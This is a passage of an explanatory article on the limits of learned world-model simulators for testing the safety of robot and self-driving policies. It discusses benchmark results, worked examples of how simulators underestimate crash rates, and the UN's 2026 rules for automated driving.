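Choromanski and colleagues also used their simulator to search for unsafe behaviour. They generated scenes with a hazard and an ambiguous instruction, then let the best policy act. The simulated robot touched a person's hand with its gripper when told to grab a red block quickly. When told to close a laptop, it didn't first remove a pair of scissors, which could have broken the screen. The robot behaved in the same unsafe ways when the researchers recreated these scenes with real props.

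There is a strong argument for using learned simulators to find dangers, because once a real test confirms a danger, the simulator's accuracy no longer matters. But developers can't confirm a safe result in the same way, because they would have to run a real test of every scene in which the simulator showed no danger. Choromanski and colleagues give examples of confirmed dangers, but they don't report what share of the predicted dangers proved real or how many real dangers the simulator missed.

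The simulator can miss harm because it underestimates how often the robot succeeds, so its low success rates don't make it a cautious test of safety. If a simulated robot fails to pick up a knife that the real robot would pick up, the test will not show any injury the real robot might cause with it. The researchers also show a generated video in which a new object suddenly appears while the gripper is handling another one.

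### A correct ranking with the wrong failure rate

A simulator can rank policies perfectly and still greatly underestimate how often they crash. In this invented example, three driving policies each face the same kind of hazard many times, and the simulator reproduces only a quarter of the crashes:

| Policy | Real crashes per 1,000 hazards | Simulated crashes per 1,000 hazards |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 |
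| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 2 |

The correlation between real and simulated crash rates is 1, and the MMRV is zero. A developer who only wants the best of the three policies can correctly choose A from the simulated results. But if the highest acceptable rate is 2.5 crashes per 1,000 hazards, all three pass in the simulator, although only A meets that limit in reality.

The developer could multiply the simulated rates by four if real trials had established that factor. The correction would fail for a policy that crashes for different reasons. Suppose policy D has six crashes per 1,000 hazards, five of them from skidding, and the simulator never generates skids. If it reproduces a quarter of the other crashes, D's simulated rate is 0.25 per 1,000. D then looks safer than A, although it crashes three times as often in reality. Even a correct ranking therefore depends on the simulator missing roughly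 the same share of each policy's crashes.

Robot simulators show a milder form of this problem. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared world models with a physics simulator on 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty. Like *ProWorld*'s model, the baseline model overrated the worst policies most, by up to 8.7 percentage points on the fitted line, because it invented successful endings for failed grasps. The paper's own model had an average bias of 0.4 points, and its ranking correlated with the true one at 0.937. But its average absolute error was 7.1 points, since overestimates and underestimates largely cancelled out in the bias. An error that size exceeds the entire failure rate of a policy that fails 5% of the time.

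An overall success rate also doesn't show how a policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested whether world models reproduce different types of failure by five robot policies. The world model that best predicted success rates had a correlation with the reference of 0.597 for success, 0.456 for planning failures and 0.348 for execution failures. With only five policies, the differences are very uncertain. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) says that a simulator should preserve the policies' risk profile as well as their ranking, but its central measure is the correlation between predicted and real success rates, which count a dropped towel and a blow to a person's head equally as failures.

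Making a simulator more pessimistic does not solve the problem either. Xu and colleagues trained one version of their robot model with every altered action labelled as a failure, including 580 that had succeeded. This version was less optimistic, but it separated good actions from bad ones much less clearly than their main method did. They therefore recommend reporting how well a model tells success from failure and its false positive rate, along with its optimism.

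### Replaying real actions in seven models

When a policy fails in a closed-loop simulation, the cause may be the policy or the simulator. *WorldOracle* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) isolated the simulator's errors by replaying actions that a robot or a person had already carried out. Each world model received the opening image and the full sequence of actions, and the researchers compared its video with what really happened.

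The test has 335 recordings in which human hands and two kinds of robot pick fruit, hang towels, pour water and open drawers. Most last about two minutes and contain several attempts. In the recordings made by people, about 40% of the attempts fail, so a model that always predicts success should do badly. In one example, the real gripper misses a piece of fruit, but the generated video shows a successful grasp.

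The researchers tested seven models, five of them on the AgiBot G2 robot. The table gives their scores out of 100 for recordings in which a human operated that robot. The outcome score measures whether the objects end up in the right state, such as in the gripper or on the table. The combined score also covers the positions and appearance of the robot's arms and the objects.

| Model | Outcome, first 30 seconds | Outcome, full recording | Combined, first 30 seconds | Combined, full recording |
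|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 72.5 | 60.3 | 73.9 | 63.3 |
| Cosmos 3 | 53.1 | 33.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| DreamDojo | 53.3 | 38.0 | 50.6 | 27.1 |
| Ctrl-World | 51.2 | 38.3 | 49.6 | 30.4 |
| IRASim | 55.6 | 42.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |

Every model's combined score fell over the longer period, and Cosmos 3 went from second place to last. A good result in a short test is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well in a long one. Choromanski and colleagues' eight-second episodes may be long enough to test a single grasp, but not a task with several steps.

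The models were also much better at predicting the robot than the objects it handled. Over the first 30 seconds, Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 for arm position and 45.4 for object position. IRASim scored 78.8 and 29.1. Duan and colleagues found a similar gap for every model they tested. The action largely determines where the arm goes, but the object's movement also depends on whether the gripper makes contact, how heavy the object is and how it slips. A video can therefore follow the commands closely and still get the result wrong. In one case, the arm moved almost correctly, but a drawer that should have been closed was still open.

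That error made the result look worse than it was, and the invented grasp made it look better. The outcome score counts both kinds of error, so it does not measure how far the models favour success. *MiraBench* contains a clearer example of a bias towards success. The instruction said the robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the model generated a clean lift. Yang and colleagues attribute this to training data in which most attempts succeeded.

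The outcome score can also make a dangerous error look small. For the fruit task, a language model wrote a separate criterion for each fruit whose position was clear. If the video wrongly shows one of three fruits in the gripper, two criteria can still be correct, which gives a score of 67. A score of 60 therefore does not mean the model predicted 60% of attempts correctly.

The benchmark covers only four tasks, and the comparison between models is not fully even because GE-Sim 2.0 was trained on data from an earlier AgiBot robot that resembles the G2. On YAM, the other robot in the test, GE-Sim 2.0 had an outcome score of 49.4 for full recordings, compared with 62.9 for Cosmos 3. Automated measures produced all the scores, though they agreed with people's preferences in about nine out of ten comparisons.

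Replaying actions also avoids a problem with closed-loop tests. When a real gripper misses, the policy may try again. If a simulator shows a successful grasp instead, the policy moves on to the next step, and the rest of the episode follows from an event that did not happen. The test then records a success and does not show what the policy would have done after the miss.

### When policy and simulator learned from the same data

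A simulator is least useful for testing a policy when both are wrong in the same situations. This can happen when both were trained on the same recordings, because both may make errors in situations missing from those recordings.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 situations, the training data shared by the policy and the simulator cover 900 well and 100 badly. The policy fails in 10 of the well-covered situations and 40 of the badly covered ones. The simulator predicts the right outcome in 90% of the well-covered situations and 20% of the badly covered ones, or 83% overall. If those rates also apply to the policy's failures, tests in the simulator reveal 9 of the 10 failures in well-covered situations and 8 of the 40 in badly covered ones, or 17 out of 50. A simulator with the same overall accuracy, but with errors unrelated to the policy's, would reveal about 42. The first simulator reveals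 only 34% of the failures, far below its overall accuracy of 83%, because most of the failures are in the situations where it is least accurate.

Both robot studies have this kind of overlap. In *WorldOracle*, the policy that produced 60 of the recordings was trained on the same AgiBot data as the world models. In Choromanski and colleagues' study, the familiar scenes resembled the training data of both the policies and the simulator. Both studies checked the predictions against real robots, so the overlap doesn't invalidate their comparisons, but good agreement in these tests may not carry over to situations outside the shared data. The edited scenes with unfamiliar objects were a better test of that, and the simulator was less able to distinguish the policies there, partly because all of them did badly.

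The choice of tests can also introduce shared error. Choromanski and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to select the dangerous scenes, and the policies they tested also belong to the Gemini family. If Gemini models do not recognise a hazard, the tests could omit it and the robot could fail to respond to it.

Broader training data should reduce the overlap. Waymo criticises simulators trained only on a company's own driving for their "limited experience", and uses Genie 3 because it learned from a much wider range of video. Like other broad video, this probably improves how rare objects look more than how the car responds to its controls. Waymo has not said how much of the driving data used to adapt Genie 3 also trained the driving software.

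### What a safety argument needs

Safety assurance means building justified confidence that a system will be acceptably safe in its intended use. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, an article from the University of York, Zou (2026) writes that prediction is only part of this. An assurance argument also has to state its assumptions, its uncertainty, the causes of danger and the conditions in which the system may operate. World models usually don't represent these explicitly. For example, if engineers tested a vehicle in clear weather, the vehicle must be able to detect when visibility worsens and work out how that affects safety.

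A simple calculation shows why the simulator's own errors belong in the argument. If a policy has no crashes in N independent tests, the 95% upper limit on its crash rate is about 3/N. If the simulator reproduces only a share r of real crashes, the limit becomes:

crash rate ≤ 3 / (N × r)

With 3,000 crash-free tests and a perfect simulator, the upper limit on the crash rate is 1 in 1,000 tests. If r is 86%, the collision recall of the Wisconsin team's model half a second before impact, the limit is about 1 in 860. With Vista's recall of 9%, it is about 1 in 90. These recall figures come from accident videos and might not apply to another test. If the simulator never generates a type of crash, r is zero for that type, and no number of tests can set a limit on it. The tests must also represent the situations the vehicle will meet on the road.

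Regulators have begun to require evidence that simulators are credible. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and that their test environments, including virtual ones, meet strict credibility criteria, according to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026). They must use simulation, track tests and road trials, and monitor their vehicles after deployment. The system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

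According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the rules require a comprehensive safety case, which is a structured argument supported by evidence. They do not set a single simulated score that a vehicle has to reach. In March, a Japanese co-chair of the group that wrote the drafts said they relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs. A manufacturer can therefore use a generative world model, but has to show that the model is credible for the tests in question. A correlation between simulated and real success rates would be weak support for a claim about crashes, because it does not show how many crashes the simulator misses.

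The UN forum put the same requirements into two international agreements. Countries in one of them recognise each other's vehicle approvals, while the other, which includes the United States, Canada and China, has no such arrangement. WAM reported that the rules would take effect roughly one month after adoption, but the UN official Francois Guichard said he expected January 2027, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald. China is also preparing mandatory national standards with more detailed technical requirements, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

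Much will depend on how authorities interpret the credibility criteria. A draft guidance document, summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, covers ways to assess a simulator's credibility. The UN working group planned to consider a refined version in September 2026.
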